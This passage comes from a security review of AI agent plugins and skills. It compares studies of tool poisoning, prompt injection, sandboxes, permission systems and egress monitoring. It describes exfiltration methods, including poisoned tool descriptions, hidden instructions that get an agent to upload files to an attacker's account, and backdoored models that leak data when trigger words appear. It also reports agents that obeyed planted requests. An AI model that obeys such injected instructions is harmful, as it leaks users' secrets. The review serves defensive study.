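| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe |

"Unsafe" means that the attack finished without detection, and "partial" means that it ran with some warning or restriction. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers repeated each test, so chance in a single run could have decided a result.

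It is also unclear what protected the three safe clients. Huang and colleagues credit refusals by the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in their text, but in their results table they credit Cline's detection of suspicious patterns and Continue's security policy. The warning they quote from Cline begins "I need to address an important security concern", which sounds like text the model generated. If the model provided the protection, a user who switches Cline to a different model could lose it without any change in the client.

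A longer paper on the same tests, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The tests can't establish that, because Cursor, which did worst, didn't run the same model as the safe clients, so either the client or the model could be the cause. The fairest comparison is among the three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop and Continue were safe and Claude Code was partly safe, which suggests that the client makes some difference.

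*Trojan Horse*, by contrast, found that the average success rate depended more on the model than on the client. When Yang, Hou and colleagues changed the model inside one client, the rate moved by 22 to 31 percentage points, compared with at most 9 when they changed the client around one model. But they gave all the clients the same tool protocol, and their automated test had no user who might read an approval prompt and refuse. Tool protocols and approval prompts are two of the main ways clients differ, so the experiment probably understates what a good client can do.

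In late 2025, five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without any check, and the other two checked them only partly. The longer paper is inconsistent about what users could see. Like the shorter paper, it rates Cline "high" for showing a call's arguments, a grade it defines as displaying all of them prominently. But it also says that Cline's users had to scroll sideways to read the full values, so a stolen key could be out of view.

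### Attackers who try again

Most of these benchmarks use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can learn from failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), one language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds, revising its text after each failure. The defending model started afresh each round. Persistence had a large effect, although these were not plugin tests and the defending models had no tools.

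On the first attempt, the attacks never worked against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and worked 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, success rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still rising when the contests ended. Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase, because in a smaller experiment with the same number of tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none.

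A plugin's author can install a popular client, test a description on it in private and publish only a version that works. The author may have to repeat the testing for each model. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one.

A plugin's description reaches everyone who uses the plugin, so even a low success rate can produce many victims. If 10,000 people installed a poisoned unit converter plugin and their agents obeyed it 1.5% of the time, as Opus 4.8 did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, about 150 people would be affected. That rate is an average over 45 scenarios, and an attacker would use whichever one worked best.

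## Limiting what a plugin can read and do

A unit converter needs a number and two unit names. If it could access nothing else, a dishonest author or an error in scanning its code would matter much less. Security engineers call this approach least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agent skills.

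Access can be limited in three ways. The operating system can restrict the plugin's process (its running code). The client can restrict the agent, which has its own file and network access. The agent's permissions can also depend on the current task, since different tasks need different access. For example, the agent may read the settings file when the developer asks for help with that file, but not when the developer asks for a distance in kilometres.

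Limits like these are useful mainly because they don't depend on the model noticing an attack. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, including tools for managing cloud systems, databases and email. They planted malicious requests, each with a plausible excuse, in material the agents read while working. On average, the agents carried out 84.8% of these requests. The four models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had no added defences. Newer models often do better, as Opus 4.8 did against poisoned tool descriptions, but an agent with access to a production database can still do a lot of damage when the model fails.

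### A sandbox for each plugin

A local plugin normally has all its user's access. In a sandbox, the client gives it access only to the folders, network addresses and environment variables on the plugin's permission list. The operating system blocks the plugin from opening any other file.

The list for the unit converter is short:

| Resource | What the converter may use |
|---|---|
| Its own program files | Read only |
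| Agent settings, memory files, SSH keys, project folders | Nothing |
| Environment variables | None |
| Network | No connections in or out |
| Other programs | None |
| Arguments from the agent | One short number and two names from a fixed list of units |

The converter can work without network access because a local MCP server exchanges messages with the client through a pipe, a direct channel between two programs on the same machine. A currency converter would need access to one address for exchange rates and perhaps one key.

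The limit in the last row guards against theft through the agent. An attacker can use a poisoned description to ask the agent for the settings file, but the call has no free text field to carry it. The number has to be short because a very long one could encode text. The operating system can't enforce this limit, so the client has to check each call against its own rules rather than the plugin author's definition of the arguments.

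Write access can be as dangerous as read access. Li and colleagues describe skills that change an agent's configuration to approve dangerous operations in advance. A plugin that can edit the client's settings might add a command that the client then runs outside the sandbox.

### What AgentBound stopped

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox of this kind for MCP servers, with permission lists based on those of Android apps. Each list states in general terms what the server does, such as reading files or using the network. When the server first runs, the user approves a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then starts the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and environment variables, behind a firewall that blocks unapproved addresses.

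The researchers wrote a server to steal the user's private SSH key and ran it three ways. Without a sandbox, it stole the key. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key.

In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight of the attacks outright and part of a ninth, which combined several techniques. One of the five it missed came from a server that reports the time. The server's description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different plugin's tool. The sandbox didn't block this attack because the time server itself stayed within its permissions.

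Tool poisoning therefore remains a problem, although a sandbox can help when the poisoned plugin is local. If the agent passes the settings file to a local converter with no network access, the converter can't send it anywhere directly. The converter's author would have to trick the agent a second time, into sending the file with another tool. The second trick isn't needed if the converter is remote, because passing it the file already sends the file off the machine.

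The sandbox added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and less than a millisecond to operations such as reading a file, so speed is a poor reason not to use one. This version of AgentBound does have a small gap, because it installs the server's package before it turns the firewall on, and packages can run code during installation.

### Who writes the list?

Many plugins need much more access than a converter does. Bühler and colleagues had a language model read the code and documentation of 296 popular MCP servers and write a permission list for each. About 83% needed outgoing network access, 80% needed environment variables and 74% needed to read files. A thief could use the same three permissions, so a list must name the specific folders, variables and addresses to protect the user. One developer who reviewed a list asked for it to grant access to the exact environment variables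 the server used.

The paper reports that 80.9% of the generated lists were correct, but that figure covers only the 21 projects that reached a decision. The researchers sent lists to 96 projects. Seventeen accepted the list, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated list was identical to a human's in 28 cases, and most of the others differed by a single permission.

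Generating a list from a plugin's code has a more basic problem. If the code steals SSH keys, an accurate list of what it needs will include the SSH folder. The AgentBound tests avoided this because the researchers wrote the lists by hand or generated them from harmless versions of the servers. A marketplace that wants the same protection has to base the list on the plugin's purpose and treat any extra access in the code as a warning.

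Tools can help with that comparison. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes one that looks for risky abilities and suggests restrictions, such as giving a server read-only access to the directories it requires. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the tool's code search found problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't analyse that language. When the tool ran the servers in a container, it flagged all nine. But five servers with different flaws got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, so the tool may have been reacting to something they had in common. The test included no harmless servers, which could have shown whether it was.

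### What the standards leave optional

MCP doesn't require a sandbox. As Bühler and colleagues explain, it defines the messages between clients and servers and leaves enforcement to the application.

A skill's author can list the tools it may use in an optional field called allowed-tools. According to Li and colleagues, the standard doesn't specify what a client must do with this field. Claude Code uses it when deciding whether to authorise a tool. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it and gives the skill whatever tools the application provides. A company could test a skill in Claude Code, see the restriction work, and then deploy the skill in a product built with the SDK, where the restriction has no effect.

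Claude Code's file and network isolation is off until the user turns it on, and Cursor's agent can read files by default without asking, so the default settings in these clients don't adequately limit what a plugin can read and do.

Installing a skill usually grants far more permission than the user intends. Li and colleagues point out that one approval covers everything the skill later tells the agent to do, in every future session, and that it stays valid even if the author changes the skill. They describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at the security firm Cato Networks disguised ransomware as a skill for making GIFs. Once approved, the skill downloaded and ran the ransomware without asking the user again.

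### Keeping secrets out of reach

A sandbox protects a secret from plugins that don't need it. But a plugin that posts to a chat service needs that service's token, and AgentBound would pass the token into the plugin's container as an environment variable, where a malicious plugin could read it.

One way to reduce the loss is to issue tokens that have few permissions and expire soon. In the running example, the settings file holds a token for the customer database. If the developer only needs the agent to look up order numbers, the database could issue a token that can read the orders table but can't change anything, and that expires after an hour. A thief who stole it at a random moment would have half an hour on average to use it. By contrast, most of the leaked secrets from 2022 that GitGuardian retested still worked in 2026. But a plugin that stays installed can steal the next token too,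 so a short lifetime helps most against a thief who gets in once.

A broker can keep the token away from the agent altogether. This is a separate program that stores the real credentials and adds them to requests on the way out:

1. The agent or plugin prepares a request to the database without a token and sends it to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the caller and checks that it may make this kind of request to this address.
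3. The broker adds the token and forwards the request.
4. It returns the database's answer, after removing any copy of the token.

The settings file then contains the broker's address but no database token, so an attacker who steals it gains little. A poisoned description can't get the agent to reveal the token either, because the token never enters its context. *ContextLeak* showed that file restrictions don't protect information the agent already has, and keeping the token out of the context also addresses this weakness.

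The broker must run under a different user account or on another machine, because otherwise a local plugin with the user's privileges could read the broker's stored credentials. The broker must also tie each credential to a fixed address, or a plugin could make it send a request containing the credential to the attacker's server.

Even a well-built broker protects only the credential. A malicious plugin with permission to query the orders table can still copy the results. Removing the plugin ends that access, whereas a stolen long-term token keeps working until somebody cancels it.

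### Choosing which servers and tools to admit

Much of the research on agent permissions controls the calls an agent makes and assumes that its tools are not malicious. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, found this assumption in several well-known defences, including Progent, which checks every tool call against programmable rules. Progent could stop an agent from passing a private key to an image generator, but it could not stop the image generator's own code from opening the key. Qu and colleagues propose "Tool Integrity", which requires the system to confine every plugin to its declared and documented behaviour. In practice, this means using a sandbox as well as rules for the agent.

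Before the agent makes any call, the client can apply a simpler control by deciding which servers the agent may use. But Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that the protocol does not require a cryptographic check of a server's identity, so clients trust a web address or a location on disk.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each server publish a small signed document stating who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first call, the client checks the signature against its own list of trusted signers. It also checks that the signer is allowed to vouch for that level of sensitivity and, if the document names particular web addresses, that the server is at one of them. The client keeps a separate list of permitted tools and refuses any other, even if an approved server advertises it. With Google's Gmail server, for instance, the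 agent can search messages and write drafts, but if a hidden instruction tells it to delete the whole mailbox, the client refuses the call before anything reaches the network.

Metere's company, Enclawed, sells the product that does this. In testing, a language model invented 27,025 tool names that might get past the list, and the client refused them all. This result is unsurprising, because the client accepts only exact matches. The handwritten tests were more useful because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't properly tie a signed document to its own web address.

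Google publishes no such document, so the Gmail connection relies on a signed description from Enclawed. The product's open version only warns when a check fails, while the stricter version blocks the connection. Metere acknowledges that an approved server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. For example, if the converter's author added a request for the settings file to a permitted tool's description, the tool's name would still match the list.

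### SkillGuard: permissions for what the agent does

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions an agent takes while it follows a skill. Each skill comes with a list of permissions in eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, running programs, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and rules. An entry can allow an action, refuse it or require the user's confirmation. It can also set limits, such as keeping file access inside the project folder.

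SkillGuard runs before every tool call, through hooks that clients provide. Shell commands need an extra check because one command can run a script that does many things. A small agent reads the script, works out which permissions it needs and compares them with the skill's list of permissions. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, which ran a script that uploaded the document to the attacker's server. The list didn't include permission to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

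Pan and colleagues used 50 malicious skill variants from *Skill-Inject* in each of two forms, one blended into the skill's normal instructions and the other inserted without disguise. The table shows how many of the 50 attacks succeeded on each agent.

| Agent and model | Blended in: before | Blended in: with SkillGuard | Blunt: before | Blunt: with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 27 | 28 | 18 |
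| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All three (of 150) | 53 (35.3%) | 31 (20.7%) | 55 (36.7%) | 27 (18.0%) |

About a fifth of all attempts still succeeded with SkillGuard. It cut the number of successes from 108 to 58, or by 46%, which is a better measure of its effect because most attempts had failed without it. Gemini CLI accounts for 45 of the remaining 58. On Codex, SkillGuard stopped nearly three-quarters of the attacks that had worked. The Claude Code numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the attacks failed on Haiku partly because it didn't finish complicated tasks of any kind.

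The attacks that still succeeded mostly used permissions the skill already had. An email skill, for example, needs permission to send email. When an attacker instructed the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, the agent used the same permission as it would for an ordinary message, so SkillGuard did not block it. Other attacks changed only the content of the work, for example by replacing politically sensitive words in a document the agent was supposed to edit.

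Pan and colleagues suggest listing permitted web addresses as well as permitted actions. That would stop an upload to an unknown server, but an email service uses one address for all its messages, so the list would have to cover recipients too. Even then, as *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes, permission for a single call can't show that an ordinary argument to an approved destination contains sensitive data. The same study found that very strict permissions can also block legitimate variations in a call.

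With SkillGuard, the agents used 24.7% more tokens on average, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. All eight lost tasks were on Codex, where the average run also took almost twice as long because the agent kept making new plans after SkillGuard blocked an action. Claude Code got faster because it tended to stop when an action was blocked.

It is hard to predict from this experiment how SkillGuard would do in a real marketplace. The researchers wrote each skill's permission list from the clean version, before adding the attack. Someone who publishes a malicious skill would also write its list, and could include permission to upload files. The test also approved every listed request automatically, while real users might refuse some, so Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the protection. However, the test blocked unlisted requests, which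 one part of SkillGuard's design refers to the user, so the results are a lower bound only if users refuse those requests too.

### Limits that depend on the task

A fixed list can't say when a permission is appropriate. The email skill may send messages, but it shouldn't send any when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox. SkillScope addresses this by judging each action against the user's request. Wu and colleagues call an action excessive if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task succeeds without it. For an action *a* and a request *p*:

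Excessive(*a*, *p*) = not Authorised(*a*, *p*) or Unnecessary(*a*, *p*)

SkillScope tests the second condition by running the skill twice on the same request, once normally and once without the action. A language model then compares the runs. The action counts as unnecessary if the second run keeps the main steps and effects the user asked for and still achieves the user's goal, even if the answer is worded differently.

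Reading the settings file to convert miles would fail both tests. Wu and colleagues give a real example, a skill called deep-work that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for the past week's chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history.

SkillScope examined 68,312 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP and found excessive actions in 6,590 of them (9.6%). Many authors write broad instructions out of carelessness, and an excessive action can be harmless, so 9.6% is not the share of skills that are malicious. About 45% of the 6,590 collected or sent too much data, which is the problem most relevant to theft. The others mainly ran commands or code that the task didn't need.

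The researchers checked a sample of 300 and estimated that 94% of SkillScope's findings were correct. That check is a better guide to the 6,590 flagged skills than a separate test on 200 skills that people had labelled. In that test, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. If it wrongly flagged skills at that rate across the whole collection, more than half of the 6,590 would be false alarms. But the labelled skills were probably harder than average, because the researchers chose them to cover many kinds of skill and operation.

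SkillScope can also rewrite a skill. It puts a condition in front of each excessive action, so that the agent sends the report to Telegram only if the user asks for that. It also splits up scripts that mix necessary and unnecessary steps. In 95 skills, this cut excessive actions from 472 to 54, counting an action once for each task in which it was excessive. The agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers deleted the actions instead, the agents completed only 144, because an action that is excessive for one request may be essential for another.

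The rewritten skill is weaker protection than a sandbox, because the condition is another instruction that the model may not follow. Some of the 54 remaining actions happened because the model missed the condition among the skill's other text, and a malicious author could write text that makes this more likely. The test also appears to use the same tasks SkillScope used to write the conditions, so the rewritten skill may do less well on new requests. Rewriting is a good repair for a careless skill, but if the skill is malicious, it would be safer to use SkillScope's findings as a reason not to install it.

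A simpler way to tie an agent to its task is to make it write a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 71% on GPT-5 and from 95% to 75% on Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly on DeepSeek-V3. A plan only reminds the agent of its task unless the client enforces it, and most of the attacks still worked.

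### Approval prompts

Designers often leave the hard cases to the user. That can work if the approval prompt gives the user enough information to decide. For a tool call, the prompt should show the full arguments, where they will go and which plugin will receive them. If an argument contains the contents of a file, the prompt should include the file's name. It should also show whether the plugin has changed since the user last approved it, and how long the new approval will last.

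Real prompts have fallen well short of this. Cursor's, for example, left out arguments. A prompt can also come too late. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, found by Check Point Research, that let a malicious project run commands before the user was asked whether to trust it.

SkillGuard lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. Session approval keeps the original limits, so approval to edit files in one folder doesn't extend to another.

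A person who sees too many prompts will stop reading them, and an attacker needs only one careless approval. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" among their 38 threats to MCP systems. The ordinary requests in Zhang and colleagues' study needed 5.67 tools on average. At that rate, a developer who makes 20 requests a day and has to approve every call would see about 113 prompts. Asking only about risky actions helps less than one might expect, since Pan and colleagues classed more than half of the permissions they rated in real skills as "dangerous".

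Sandboxes and permission lists let the client allow or refuse routine actions without asking the developer. Pan and colleagues found that 476 of 1,260 real skills contained no explicit instruction to use a file, website or other protected resource. Many of those could probably start with an empty permission list, like the unit converter. If the converter then tried to open the settings file, the client should refuse without asking.

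## Checking what leaves the deployment

Permissions can't stop every theft, because agents and plugins often need the same access an attacker would use. But the attacker still has to get the data out. An output boundary check inspects data, or its destination, before the data leaves the agent or the machine. What it can catch depends first on where in the system it runs.

### Three boundaries

Data can leave in the answer the agent shows the user, in the arguments of a tool call, or in network traffic.

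Checking the agent's answer in the chat can catch a password printed in it, but misses both main ways of stealing the developer's settings file. The converter's code can send the file without involving the model, or a poisoned description can make the agent send it in a tool call. Either way, the developer still sees a harmless answer of 42.16 kilometres.

A check on arguments runs in the client, after the model writes a tool call and before the plugin receives it. At that point the client has the full arguments in readable form and knows which plugin they are for. But the check can't monitor what a plugin's code does on its own.

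A check on network traffic usually runs in a proxy, a program that outgoing connections must pass through. The check covers both plugin code and the agent's own commands, if neither can bypass the proxy. Since most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally identify only the site a program is contacting. To read the contents, it has to decrypt and re-encrypt each connection.

| How the settings file leaves | Answer | Tool-call arguments | Network traffic |
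|---|---|---|---|
| A local plugin's code reads the file and sends it | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |
| The agent passes the file to a remote plugin | Not visible | Visible | Visible, but as traffic to an approved plugin |
| The agent passes the file to a local plugin, which sends it on | Not visible | Visible | Visible |
| The agent runs a command that uploads the file | Not visible | Visible, unless a script hides the upload | Visible |

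The last column is accurate only if the proxy covers everything, which isn't always true. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own network rules. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, local MCP servers now run outside that machine, partly because some of them need to reach programs on the user's real computer. The network rules therefore don't cover a local plugin's own connections. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which local plugins to allow.

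### Leaks behind a harmless answer

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a check on the answer can miss. The eBay researchers built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had it summarise web pages. The client automatically copied each page's text into the model's context, where the researchers had also put an access key. The pages contained an instruction to send that key to an attacker's server in a web request.

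They varied the position of the instruction on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was supposed to send the key whole or in four pieces. That made 16 combinations, and they ran each one 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88% (the paper's summary gives about 89%). In 95% of those runs, the final answer was a harmless-looking summary of the page, so a check on the answer would have found nothing wrong.

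The 423 runs are those in which a request reached the attacker, whether or not it contained the key. When told to send the key whole, the agent contacted the attacker in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 232. When told to split the key into four pieces, it contacted the attacker in 185 of 240 runs, but the first request contained a recognisable piece in only 63. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four pieces arrived. The study is therefore good evidence that this agent would give away a whole key, but much weaker evidence that it could send one in pieces.

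### Warning the model or blocking the connection

Lan and colleagues then added defences to a setup in which the unprotected agent had leaked every time. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
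| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Search for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Search for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

Warning the model helped a little. The tags alone made no difference, and the gap between 67% and 57% is only three runs, which could easily be chance.

With the allowlist, the attack fooled the model in all 30 runs, but the client blocked the request every time. This outcome was guaranteed because the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's address that was not on the list. The test doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to send data out through a permitted site, or how many legitimate requests the list would block in normal use.

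The paper's blocklist looks for numeric addresses, certain unusual domain endings, and suspicious words such as "steal". A real attacker is unlikely to choose such an address. The paper calls this "redirect detection", but the rule it describes doesn't follow redirects.

The two content searches inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model writes one. Yet the share of runs with an attempt fell to 23% and 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would detect it. Either something else differed in those runs or the paper counted attempts differently, so the zeros in the last column are poor evidence that content searches work.

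The 88% is also a poor guide to current products. The researchers tested one small model, gave it very short standing instructions and put the key directly in its context. They acknowledge that this setup favours the attacker, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because their malicious instructions were simple. They expect more capable models to be at least as vulnerable, since those models follow instructions better. Opus 4.8's 1.5% against poisoned tool descriptions suggests otherwise, at least for that kind of attack.

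Stronger models still fail when the malicious request comes from the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the user's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that training the model couldn't solve this, because the instruction came from the user. Only a limit on reading the file or contacting the address would have stopped the theft.

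### What an allowlist can miss

A network allowlist names the sites that programs may contact, and the proxy refuses all others. More specific entries work better. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends a filtering proxy that specifies particular web addresses and access methods, so that a plugin might be able to fetch one page but not upload anything. A program can still send data out by putting it in the web address it requests, as the agent in Lan and colleagues' experiments did with the key.

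A permitted site may also redirect the program to a different site. If the proxy checks only the first address, the data can end up at a site that isn't on the list, so the proxy has to check each new address too. Even then, it can't detect that an attacker has taken over a permitted site.

The list in force may also be longer than the one an administrator wrote. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found that Anthropic's hosted agent service added six entries to the customer's list without notice, including sentry.io, an error-reporting company's site. Pluto Security doesn't report any theft through these sites, but a customer who reviewed only their own settings wouldn't know about them.

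### The right site but the wrong account

In January 2026, the agent's code in Claude Cowork could contact only a few sites, but files could still leave through one of them, Anthropic's own API. Programs use this service to communicate with Claude, and Cowork can't work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the problem two days after Cowork's release, and Willison (2026) covered it on January 14. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a document that poses as a skill, and asks for an analysis of the folder. Hidden text in the document gets the agent to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's access key, so the file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork doesn't ask for approval at any point.

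PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 sent out customer records in the same way.

The proxy found Anthropic's address on the allowlist and let the request through, as the allowlist's designers intended. But all of Anthropic's API customers use that address, so the access key, not the address, identifies who will receive a file. The same is true of any service with many customers, such as a code host or a cloud storage provider. An allowlist that permits the developer's code host also permits the attacker's account there, unless the check identifies the account as well as the site.

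Anthropic already knew about the weakness. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described it in the part of claude.ai that runs code. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

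Anthropic described a fix close to that suggestion in May 2026. Each virtual machine has its own session token. A proxy decrypts the traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks a type of request that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. The proxy runs on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

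Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the site offers. The fix is incomplete by that standard. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the proxy decrypts only traffic to Anthropic's API. It allows connections to GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm based only on the site's name, so it can't check which account they use. All three accept uploads from anyone with an account. Embrace The Red had warned that other permitted sites might allow similar thefts, though neither source demonstrates one.

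Cowork can also control the user's Chrome browser, which runs outside the virtual machine with the user's logins. Pluto Security points out that the virtual machine's network rules don't apply to the browser either.

### Searching the contents for secrets

A destination check can't stop data from going to a legitimate place, so many products also search outgoing data for secrets.

The simplest way to check outgoing data for secrets is to look for known formats. Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, and a private SSH key file starts with a standard line. This catches careless leaks with little effort, but it misses a database password that a person made up, because the password has no known format. Some tools therefore also look for text with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its characters are. These tools raise false alarms on harmless random-looking text, such as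 the hash of a file. They also tend to miss a key that is sent in short pieces, because a few characters can't have high entropy.

A client that stores the developer's tokens can instead search for exact copies of them. This works for secrets of any format and causes few false alarms, but it fails if anyone changes the secret first, as Claude did in Anthropic's exercise by encoding the credentials.

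In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) compared several detectors on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 separates attacks from harmless prompts perfectly. A search for exact text scored 0.73, and a search that tolerated small differences scored 0.80. A classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 0.998 and could raise an alarm before the model wrote any output. The test was easy for the classifier because the researchers knew where in the context the secrets were. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

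These detectors have not been shown to catch secrets sent through tool-call arguments, the route that matters most here. Chauhan and Revankar exclude such secrets from their study.

#### Planted fake secrets

A defender can also plant fake secrets among the real ones and watch for them in outgoing data, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested skills in containers.

Suppose there are *m* real secrets and *k* fakes, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random. If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability *β*, then Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of catching the thief as:

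*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

The developer's settings file holds two real tokens. With two fakes added and a detector that misses 5% of leaks, the chance of catching a plugin that takes one token at random is 2/4 × 0.95, or about 48%. With six fakes, it rises to 71%. A plugin that takes the whole file is easier to catch because it takes the fakes too, so a single fake would give a 95% chance.

The formula assumes the thief chooses without knowing which token is which. But a settings file normally lists each token beside the name of its server, so a thief who wants the database token can take only that one. The chance of detection is then zero, however many fakes there are. A convincing fake token would need its own fake server entry. Encoding also makes fakes harder to detect, just as it does with real secrets.

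#### Limits on volume

A thief can defeat a check on single messages by sending the secret a little at a time. The defence is to keep a running total of the estimated leakage across the conversation. Chauhan and Revankar tried this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with about six small leaks. Their running score caught attacks that checks on single turns had missed. They built the test themselves and describe the results as preliminary. Because the score is an estimate, it can't guarantee a limit on how much leaks.

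*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination a budget for hidden data. The monitor estimates how many bits of hidden data a message could carry and subtracts them from the budget, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

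Counting hidden data matters because an agent can encode a secret in details such as the spacing or word choice of an ordinary-looking message to a permitted site. Neither an allowlist nor a search for secrets would catch this. Metere's monitor also rewrites messages into a standard form to remove such details. Rephrasing may be acceptable for chat messages, but it would ruin program code or a figure in an invoice. In tests of 15 hiding methods, the monitor removed every hidden signal that it could remove without spoiling the message, but Metere chose the methods and sells the product.

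No leakage budget can be zero because, as Metere notes, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. But a slow leak may be harmless if the secret expires soon enough. At eight bits an hour, a 256-bit database token would take 32 hours to leak. If the token expires after one hour, the thief would have only eight bits of it by then.

### Filters that inspected only incoming text

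A content filter also can't stop theft if it checks only incoming data. Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated this in April, in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, with open models they had trained to steal. The malicious component was the model rather than a plugin, but a poisoned plugin can cause a similar result. When a question contained certain ordinary topic words, the model looked up stored information about the user, encoded it and sent it to the attacker's server in what looked like a search request. It did this for more than 94% of the questions designed to trigger it.

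The researchers tested a set of ranking programs that discard irrelevant search results, and two products that look for malicious content, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. All of these filters inspected the search results on their way back to the model, after the stolen data had already left in the request.

The filters blocked some of the replies that the attacker's server could use to steer the user into revealing more. Ranking and LLM Guard together let through 27% of replies that contained open instructions, and 81% when the attacker worked the same hints into relevant factual text. But even blocking every reply would not have recovered the data already sent. The filters were set up to inspect search results, so these figures don't show how well the same products would inspect outgoing requests.

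Zhang and Pei propose four defences, none of which they tested:

- Allow search and web tools to contact only approved sites, and limit the amount and randomness of the data in each web address.
- Inspect tool-call arguments for long unreadable strings and for anything taken from the agent's stored memory.
- Require explicit permission before the same run can both read private memory and send data to an arbitrary address.
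- Check where a downloaded model came from, and test its tool calls for hidden behaviour.

The first three would also make sense against a malicious plugin. The second is harder than it sounds, because the client can't tell that encoded text came from memory unless it has tracked the text's source.

### An installed plugin is an allowed destination

Suppose the unit converter is a remote server. The client has to connect to it, so any allowlist that lets the converter work also lets the agent send it the settings file. Checking the account doesn't help, because the attacker runs the whole service. *Trivial Trojans* makes the same point about a weather plugin that gets the agent to pass on data from a banking plugin.

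That leaves the arguments, which the Model Context Protocol does little to limit because the plugin's author writes the schema. The protocol requires servers to validate their inputs, but this only protects a server from bad data and doesn't stop a malicious server from accepting a stolen file.

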